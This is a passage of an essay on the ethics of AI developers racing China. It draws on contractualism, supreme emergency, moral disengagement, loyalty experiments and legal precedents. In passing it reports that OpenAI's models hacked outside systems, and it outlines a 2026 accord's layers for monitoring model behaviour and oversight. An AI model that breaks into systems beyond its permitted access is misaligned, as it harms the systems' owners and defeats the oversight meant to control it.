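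The philosopher Johann Frick asks whether each person could accept a risk, given her own prospects. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks we may choose the riskier vaccine, because the gamble is in each child's interest. About as many would die if doctors knew beforehand which thousand children it would fail to protect, but those children could reasonably object, since they would be giving up their lives to spare others a paralyzed leg.

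Frick's test exposes a gap in the break-even calculation. The calculation used a single value of *D*, the badness of domination, for everyone, but people who already live under a dictator have less to lose. In the first set of invented numbers, racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent but cuts the risk of domination from 30 to 10 percent. Suppose half of humanity is free and would find domination half as bad as the catastrophe, while the other half already lives under dictators and would find it only a twentieth as bad.

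| Who bears the risk | Expected loss if democracies race | Expected loss if they slow down |
|---|---|---|
| People who are now free (*D* = 0.5) | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| People already living under dictators (*D* = 0.05) | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.8% |

Losses are expressed as shares of a full catastrophe. Racing is slightly better on average, but it makes half of humanity considerably worse off to protect the other half. A consequentialist could accept that, but on Frick's test, the people who already live under dictators have a serious objection.

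Almost any policy makes somebody's prospects a little worse, so the test would be unusable if every small loss could block a decision. But adding five percentage points to the risk of permanent catastrophe is not a small loss. If racing improved everyone's prospects, though, the leadership claim would pass, and a developer could honestly tell people in both groups that he was acting for them too. So it matters more whether a democratic lead would serve everyone than how much Americans owe one another.

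A government may also do some things to its own citizens that it may not do to foreigners, such as taxing them, drafting them into the army and exposing them to some dangers. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. Canada could decide how much smoke Canadians should put up with, but not how much Americans should. The ruling is a better moral precedent for AI than a legal one, because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

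### What do people want?

Nobody has asked humanity to consent to the risk, but pollsters have asked some people related questions. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted it to develop as fast as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the rules. SCSP exists to strengthen American competitiveness, so it is unlikely to have slanted the survey toward this result.

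However, respondents were weighing safety against speed, not against a Chinese lead. Many of those 80 percent may also want their country to stay ahead, and might answer differently if they thought rules would make it lose the lead.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in these results, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, but the results are broadly consistent with Gallup's.

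People in other countries trust the American government less than the leadership claim would require. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union. Respondents tended to trust the United States more than China, as the claim's defenders would expect, but in the typical country neither had the trust of a majority.

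These surveys are more than a year old and predate the attacks by OpenAI's agents and the public alarm of September 2026. A poll is also not the same as consent, since a majority can't accept a risk of death on behalf of the minority. But the surveys offer little support for a developer's claim that the public would accept the danger for the sake of the race.

### Supreme emergency

Under some theories of war, a community may break even the strongest rules to survive. In December 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. He wrote that small nations "must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights and freedom", and that the letter of the law should not obstruct its defenders in a "supreme emergency". Leaders could still use his argument to justify endangering people for the sake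 of those people's own freedom.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer took up Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that leaders may override the rights of innocent people if a danger is imminent, is of an exceptional kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people, and cannot be averted any other way. Walzer thought Britain met these conditions after the fall of France in 1940, when bombers were almost its only means of striking at Germany and a Nazi victory threatened everything decent in human life. He thought Britain was then justified in bombing German cities, although this would kill civilians.

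Walzer thought this permission had expired long before the bombing reached its peak, because by then the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany too. He also believed that leaders who act on it still do something wrong and should feel guilty.

Many philosophers think that nobody has such a permission. C. A. J. Coady, in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004), asks why only states should have it. If Britain could bomb civilians to save its community, a stateless people facing destruction could presumably do so too, and many terrorists say that they are in this position. Coady concludes that the permission is too dangerous to grant to anyone. Walzer himself warned that politicians use words like "emergency" and "crisis" to prepare people for brutality.

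The leadership claim doesn't clearly meet either of his conditions. In 1940 Hitler had conquered most of Western Europe. Today the United States is ahead of China in AI, and the evidence that China would use a lead to enslave other peoples is much weaker than it was for Nazi Germany. Defenders can answer that a country that falls behind a self-improving AI may never catch up, so it would be foolish to wait until the danger is imminent. This is a serious reply, but accepting it would turn an exception meant for emergencies into a permanent policy.

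Walzer faced this problem with nuclear weapons. He wrote that they had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. He reluctantly accepted deterrence as a bad way of coping with it because there might be no practical alternative, but he thought governments had to keep looking for one. His view of deterrence is the best precedent for the leadership claim, since a nuclear war would also have killed people in countries that had no part in the conflict. The precedent is imperfect because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons when he wrote and hoped never to fire them, whereas AI developers are building the dangerous systems in order to use them.

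An argument for saving one community also cannot easily justify endangering all humanity. The people of Hamburg died in raids meant to save Britain, but the raids could not have destroyed Britain. Leaders who risk human extinction also risk the community they want to save. Walzer valued a political community partly because it links its present members with their ancestors and descendants, and extinction would end that link for every community. If domination is nearly certain and extinction very unlikely, taking the risk might still be in the community's interest, but people in other communities have not agreed to it.

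### If China had the same license

McMahan says that the view that national partiality is justified "only in our case" isn't worth discussing. If loyalty permits Americans to endanger the world for their country's sake, it permits the Chinese to do so for theirs. Suppose each country that felt threatened could impose a separate 5 percent risk of extinction. If two countries did so, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent, and if ten did, it would be about 40 percent. Everyone would be less safe, including the people each government meant to protect. Each country's race to develop AI would also give other governments better grounds for declaring an emergency.

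Defenders could argue that loyalty licenses such risk only when a country really does face domination. China's leaders might lose power if America pulled far ahead, but that would not necessarily mean their people were enslaved. This limit is reasonable in principle, but each government would judge its own danger. A Chinese official thinking of the Opium Wars and the Japanese invasion might sincerely expect domination, especially after reading Aschenbrenner on the advantages of a decisive lead. The limit would therefore need evidence of danger that people outside the two governments could check.

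They could also limit the license to democracies. But then the argument would no longer rest on loyalty, because they would have to explain why democracy matters so much to the people they put at risk. One common reason is that people should have some say in decisions that affect them. That reason also supports giving foreigners a say in how much danger the democracies create.

Pogge thinks that people who help design international institutions should set aside their national loyalties and consider everyone those institutions affect. Such people might well let each country defend itself against domination, since they would want that protection for their own country. But they would have little reason to let each country decide alone how much risk of extinction the others must bear.

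### Conditions for a license

A country might still be justified in taking some of this risk. The arguments about loyalty, risk and emergency support six conditions, some of them more disputed than others:

1. The threat must be real. A government needs evidence that its rival would dominate other peoples, and it isn't enough that the rival is powerful or represses its own citizens. Hardly anyone disputes this, but Walzer would also require the threat to be imminent, and people who expect AI to improve itself quickly think that would be too late.
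2. There must be no safer means. If export controls, better security or an agreement with the rival would prevent domination, the government may not choose a more dangerous way. The principle is widely accepted. The dispute is about how hard a government has to try for an agreement before it can say that none is available.
3. The risk must be in proportion to the danger it averts. This is where philosophers disagree most. Consequentialists compare the totals, Frick considers each person's prospects, and Pogge forbids any discount for foreigners. Someone who shares Compton's reported view would refuse all but a tiny risk of extinction, whatever the benefit.
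4. A public authority must make the decision. A company's directors answer to its shareholders and have no mandate to gamble with other people's lives. Walzer gives his permission to political leaders, though Coady's question about stateless peoples shows that it isn't obvious why. There is also the question of who would really control a democratic lead.
5. Those exposed must have a voice. If every country had a veto, one dictator could block a policy that protected everyone else. At the least, though, a government can publish its estimates of the risk, hear objections from other countries and answer them. How much more it owes them, such as a vote or a share of the benefits, is very much disputed.
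6. The license must end when the threat does. The bombing of German cities and the Manhattan Project both outlasted the danger that had prompted them. Few people would reject this condition in principle, but a leader can always say that his lead isn't yet safe. A government should therefore say in advance what would make it stop, such as an agreed limit that inspectors can verify.

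## How does the appeal move blame away from the developer, and how much stays?

A developer who met every condition for taking the risk would have done nothing wrong. But people seldom check those conditions before deciding whom to blame. Talk of a race with China can turn their attention elsewhere before anyone has shown that the race is necessary. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes this way of losing sight of one's own part in a harm.

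Bandura thought decent people mostly refrain from harming others because they would reproach themselves afterwards. In a 1999 paper he described eight ways of escaping that self-reproach. In *moral justification*, a person presents a harmful act as serving a worthy cause. Bandura's example was Alvin York, an American conscript in the First World War who believed his religion forbade killing. His commanding officer used passages from the Bible to change his mind, and York became one of the most famous soldiers of the war. In *displaced responsibility*, a person attributes his act to the authority that told him to do it. In *advantageous comparison*, he makes his act look better by comparing it with something worse. Bandura noted that Americans had minimized the destruction of Vietnam by describing the war as saving the Vietnamese from Communist enslavement.

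York may have been right to fight, but Bandura's account still applies to him, because a sound reason can quiet the conscience as well as a bad one can. The leadership claim is a moral justification in Bandura's sense whether or not it is true, because it presents a dangerous project as a defense of democracy. Whether the other two mechanisms appear depends on how the claim is made.

### Four ways to shift the blame

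A developer can blame a rival by saying that the rival left the company no choice. Transformer quotes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir: "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI." Almost anything an American company does looks good beside that alternative. The comparison is unfair because it omits a careful American developer, which is what critics of a reckless one usually want. It also makes the company's decision look like China's. Chinese spending may give a company a reason to build a dangerous model, but the company's directors still have to decide to build it.

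Other speakers shift blame to the state by saying they serve national security. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In a war, the government decides and its suppliers follow, so the word "war" displaces responsibility by encouraging readers to hold the government responsible for what the suppliers make. But here the supplier was urging the government to fight, and Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. A company that helps persuade officials to adopt a goal can't then claim that they imposed it.

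The word "we" can spread blame so widely that nobody bears much of it, which Bandura called diffusion of responsibility. In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen warned that China might win global dominance and that "we — the United States and the West" might not. That "we" covers several hundred million people, nearly all of whom have no say in which models American companies train or when they release them. "We must move faster" sounds like a nation's resolve, but replacing "we" with "the boards of OpenAI and Google" raises the question of who authorized them. The "we" in Amodei's title *We Must Pace the Frontier* is just as vague, though his essay goes on to say what companies and governments should each do.

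Speakers can also shift blame to their critics by accusing them of helping the enemy. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who heads the American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, said Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Sykes and Matza call this condemnation of the condemners, which fits better than anything on Bandura's list. Foreign governments do run propaganda campaigns, so Kelly may have been partly right. But Sanders's warning could be correct even if the Chinese government welcomed it for its own reasons. Kelly's reply could also discourage employees from reporting a danger, since they would risk looking disloyal as well as difficult.

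### Experiments on loyalty

People may change their moral standards when their own country is at fault. Leidner and Castano (2012), in *Morality shifting in the context of intergroup violence*, proposed that people protect their group's good name by judging its violence less by harm and fairness and more by loyalty and authority. In their third study, they confirmed that people did this because the group's image was threatened, not merely because they were reminded that they belonged to it. The shift depended on how much people glorified their group but not on how attached they were to it.

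*Ingroup glorification, moral disengagement, and justice in the context of collective violence* (Leidner, Castano and colleagues, 2010) describes three studies in which Americans and Britons read reports of coalition troops mistreating prisoners and civilians in Iraq. Participants who glorified their country demanded less justice for the victims when the troops were from their own country than when the troops were from another coalition country. These studies concern harm that soldiers had already done, so they are a better guide to how the public might judge an American developer after an accident than to why a developer takes risks beforehand.

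Competition may also change how loyalty affects people. In *Blind loyalty?*, Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) gave participants number puzzles and paid them for each one they said they had solved, so they could cheat by exaggerating. In one experiment, 120 members of four college fraternities earned money for their houses. Some received a note from their house president wishing them luck. Others received a note saying that they faced tough competition from two other houses and that the president knew they could win. In two online experiments, groups of three strangers chatted for three minutes about either loyalty or the weather, and those who discussed loyalty then pledged it to their group.

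| Percentage who cheated | Loyal, rivalry not stressed | Others, rivalry not stressed | Loyal, rivalry stressed | Others, rivalry stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternities (120 people) | 23 | 55 | 66 | 42 |
| First online experiment (208) | 31 | 65 | 51 | 60 |
| Second online experiment (209) | 40 | 66 | 60 | 56 |

When nobody stressed the rivalry, loyal people cheated much less than the others. Stressing it made the loyal cheat significantly more and had no significant effect on anyone else, but this only erased the difference between them. The loyal did not cheat significantly more than the others under competition in any of the three experiments, although the difference was close to significant in the fraternities. The abstract's statement that the loyal "cheated more" when competition was high is therefore too strong, unless it means that they cheated more than loyal people did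 without competition.

These results need extra caution because of misconduct findings against Francesca Gino, one of the three authors. GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that a Harvard investigation found she had manipulated data in at least four studies, and that the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies any misconduct. The loyalty paper is not among the four articles that Harvard asked journals to retract, and it names Hildreth, not Gino, as the contact for data. A later team obtained raw data from six of its nine studies, including both online experiments, but was not checking for fraud. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, describes a project that asked Gino's co-authors who had collected the data for 138 of her papers, and left readers and editors to judge what the answers meant. Until an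 independent team repeats the experiments, the finding about competition is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

A larger study found little sign that loyalty to a partner makes people more dishonest. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) ran seven experiments with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico, and published their plans before collecting data. Commitment to another person raised the odds of dishonesty by an estimated 8 percent, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 3 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. An honesty oath lowered the odds by about 21 percent. When people took the oath and were also committed to a partner, the odds fell by only an estimated 5 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect.

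The team that obtained Hildreth's data was studying how groups lie together. Its paper, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), combined the results of 123 experimental treatments, in which 10,923 people made 87,771 decisions. In the most common game, one player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, then does the same with another die. If the reports match, both players are paid that amount, so two sixes pay best. Honest players would match only one time in six.

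Groups averaged about 36 on a scale from 0 for honest groups to 100 for groups that lied as profitably as possible. Most groups therefore gave up some of the money they could have made by lying. Players lied more when their partners lied, and more as the game went on. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another team repeated the original die game and found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

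Leib and colleagues also found that groups lied less when lying cost another participant or a charity money. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests that managers could curb dishonesty by drawing attention to the people it hurts. If AI companies are similar, it matters whether their employees talk about the people they might endanger or only about the rival they want to beat.

It is doubtful that these results apply to AI developers. The players could lie without any fear of punishment, most were in laboratories, and online players in Hildreth's experiments earned five cents a puzzle. AI developers work together for years and face courts and reporters. Their critics also mainly accuse them of endangering people, not of lying. The experiments make it plausible that rivalry could weaken a loyal group's scruples, but they can't show that this has happened at OpenAI or Anthropic,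 or that either company's reason for racing is bad.

### The physicist who left

If the reason is good, the developer is justified in building the system, but the justification comes with duties. He has to find out whether the threat is real, keep the danger as low as his purpose allows, and stop when the threat ends. A doctor may give a patient a toxic drug to treat cancer, but she still has to check the diagnosis, use the lowest dose that works, and end the treatment when the cancer is gone.

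Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, took the duty to stop more seriously than almost anyone else who worked on the atomic bomb. He began studying whether a bomb was possible in 1939, while in Liverpool, because he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. He later recalled his shock that March when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, the head of the British team told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas.

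In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and thought they could debate its use afterwards. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few feared for their careers. The hope of ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to stay, but most of them had joined for a different one. They should have examined the new reason afresh, because building a bomb to deter Hitler from using his own is very different from building one to use against a country that had none.

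By 1942 Germany had given up hope of building a bomb in time for the war, so for more than two years the Allied scientists were racing against a weapon that nobody was about to finish. They were not to blame for this, because they had good grounds for their fear and little means of checking it. If their work was unjustified during those years, their honest mistake would excuse them. But a developer can claim this excuse only if he has tried to learn the truth, and he loses it once he knows better. A company that says it must race with China therefore has to keep examining the evidence about China, including evidence that would weaken its case.

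Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise concerns the danger of the technology. To follow Rotblat's example, Anthropic would also need to make a promise about the threat from China. It could say what it would do if China accepted a verified limit, or if good intelligence showed that Chinese developers were much further behind than it had thought. The end of the threat will probably be harder to recognize than it was in 1944, because China is unlikely to abandon AI as Germany abandoned the bomb. The threat might instead fade gradually, which would make it easy for a company to keep going for one more model.

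Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and a developer could say that stopping would be equally useless because another company would build the same system. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this kind of argument using the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought it was too simple to say that George must therefore accept, because each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

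Amodei answers that a careful company makes the others more careful. That is a good answer if it is true, and outsiders can look for signs of it. But a company that says others would take its place also admits that the democracies don't need it to keep their lead.

### Has the state ordered the work?

Rotblat worked on a weapon that governments had decided to build. American officials have encouraged AI companies to move fast and have bought their models, but have not ordered the companies to develop frontier AI. A developer who says he acts for the state therefore claims an authority that the state has not clearly given him.

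American law offers a useful comparison, because it sometimes protects a company that made a dangerous product for the government. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned when he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out three conditions under which a military supplier can avoid liability for a defective design:

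1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that officials who choose a design have to weigh safety against military needs, and that state law should not punish the supplier for their choice. Justice Antonin Scalia contrasted this with an officer who orders ordinary helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, nobody in the government chose that feature, so the manufacturer cannot cite the government's judgment as a defense.

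A frontier model is much more like the helicopter ordered by model number. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what data to use, how long to train and what the model should refuse to do, and the government buys the result. No official approved a specification setting how much risk of losing control was acceptable. The first condition is therefore not met, and the second cannot be applied.

The third condition is a good moral rule even where the law doesn't require it. A company can fairly say that officials accepted the danger only if it has told them how dangerous it thinks its systems are. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House left out the danger of losing control of AI. That omission might matter little in court, since officials could have read about the danger in the news, but it matters more morally because OpenAI was asking them to help it go faster.

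A company would have a much better claim that officials were to blame if the government did legally compel it to build a system, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The company would still have to warn those officials of the dangers, and its managers could still resign. The officials' blame would not necessarily reduce the company's, since two people who carry out a robbery together can each be fully to blame.

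### Promises to the president

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start".

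*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models don't break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

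Sacks's phrase can mean taking responsibility for a job, as a lifeguard does for a beach, or for a harm, by answering for it and paying compensation. The companies took responsibility in the first sense. They did not agree to pay anyone, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The experiments on oaths, which may be weak evidence, suggest that a promise can make people somewhat more honest but may do little when they also feel committed to a partner.

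Even so, the accord makes it harder for developers to shift blame to the state, because a company that has promised to control its models can't easily say later that safety was the government's job. But after an accident, officials can now blame the companies by saying they relied on the companies' promise to prevent it. The companies could still say they were serving the government's strategy, so citizens could end up with each side blaming the other.

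The accord's value depends on how companies respond to bad news. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's managers were unwilling to act on a danger its employees had seen. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff could help, if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

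Outside auditors could also help, though Karpf's doubts about Amodei's evaluators apply to any auditors the companies choose and pay. Karpf compared Amodei's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its fraudulent accounts.

The four layers could reduce the risk of a race and show that a developer takes that duty seriously. But none of them addresses whether a company should build a more dangerous system at all, so they can't establish that the race is justified.

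### The suit to halt frontier development

Six weeks later, on November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. *Claims Journal* reported that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

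Those warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew of the danger. But a company should not be worse off for telling the truth. If courts treated every warning as an admission of guilt, lawyers would advise executives to stop giving them, and the public would know less. It is fairer to criticize a company for what it did after it gave the warning.

In its leaked prospectus, which Basu describes, Anthropic also warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps to protect a company from investors who later say that it misled them. Investors can read it and decide not to buy. Everyone else bears the same risk of catastrophe without having been offered a choice, so the warning does not settle what Anthropic owes them.

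The plaintiffs may lose for reasons that have little to do with blame. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. A judge might also hesitate to stop five American developers when the order would not bind any Chinese one. The companies could then use the leadership claim to argue that an order to stop would harm the public.

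The contractor defense would probably not help the companies. It protects suppliers from some claims under state law, and the nonprofits are relying on state law, but the companies would have to show that the government had approved the design of their models. They would do better to argue that their work is justified. That would require them to explain how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they have done to prevent it and why a slower pace would not work, which a developer with a sound reason should be able to do anyway.
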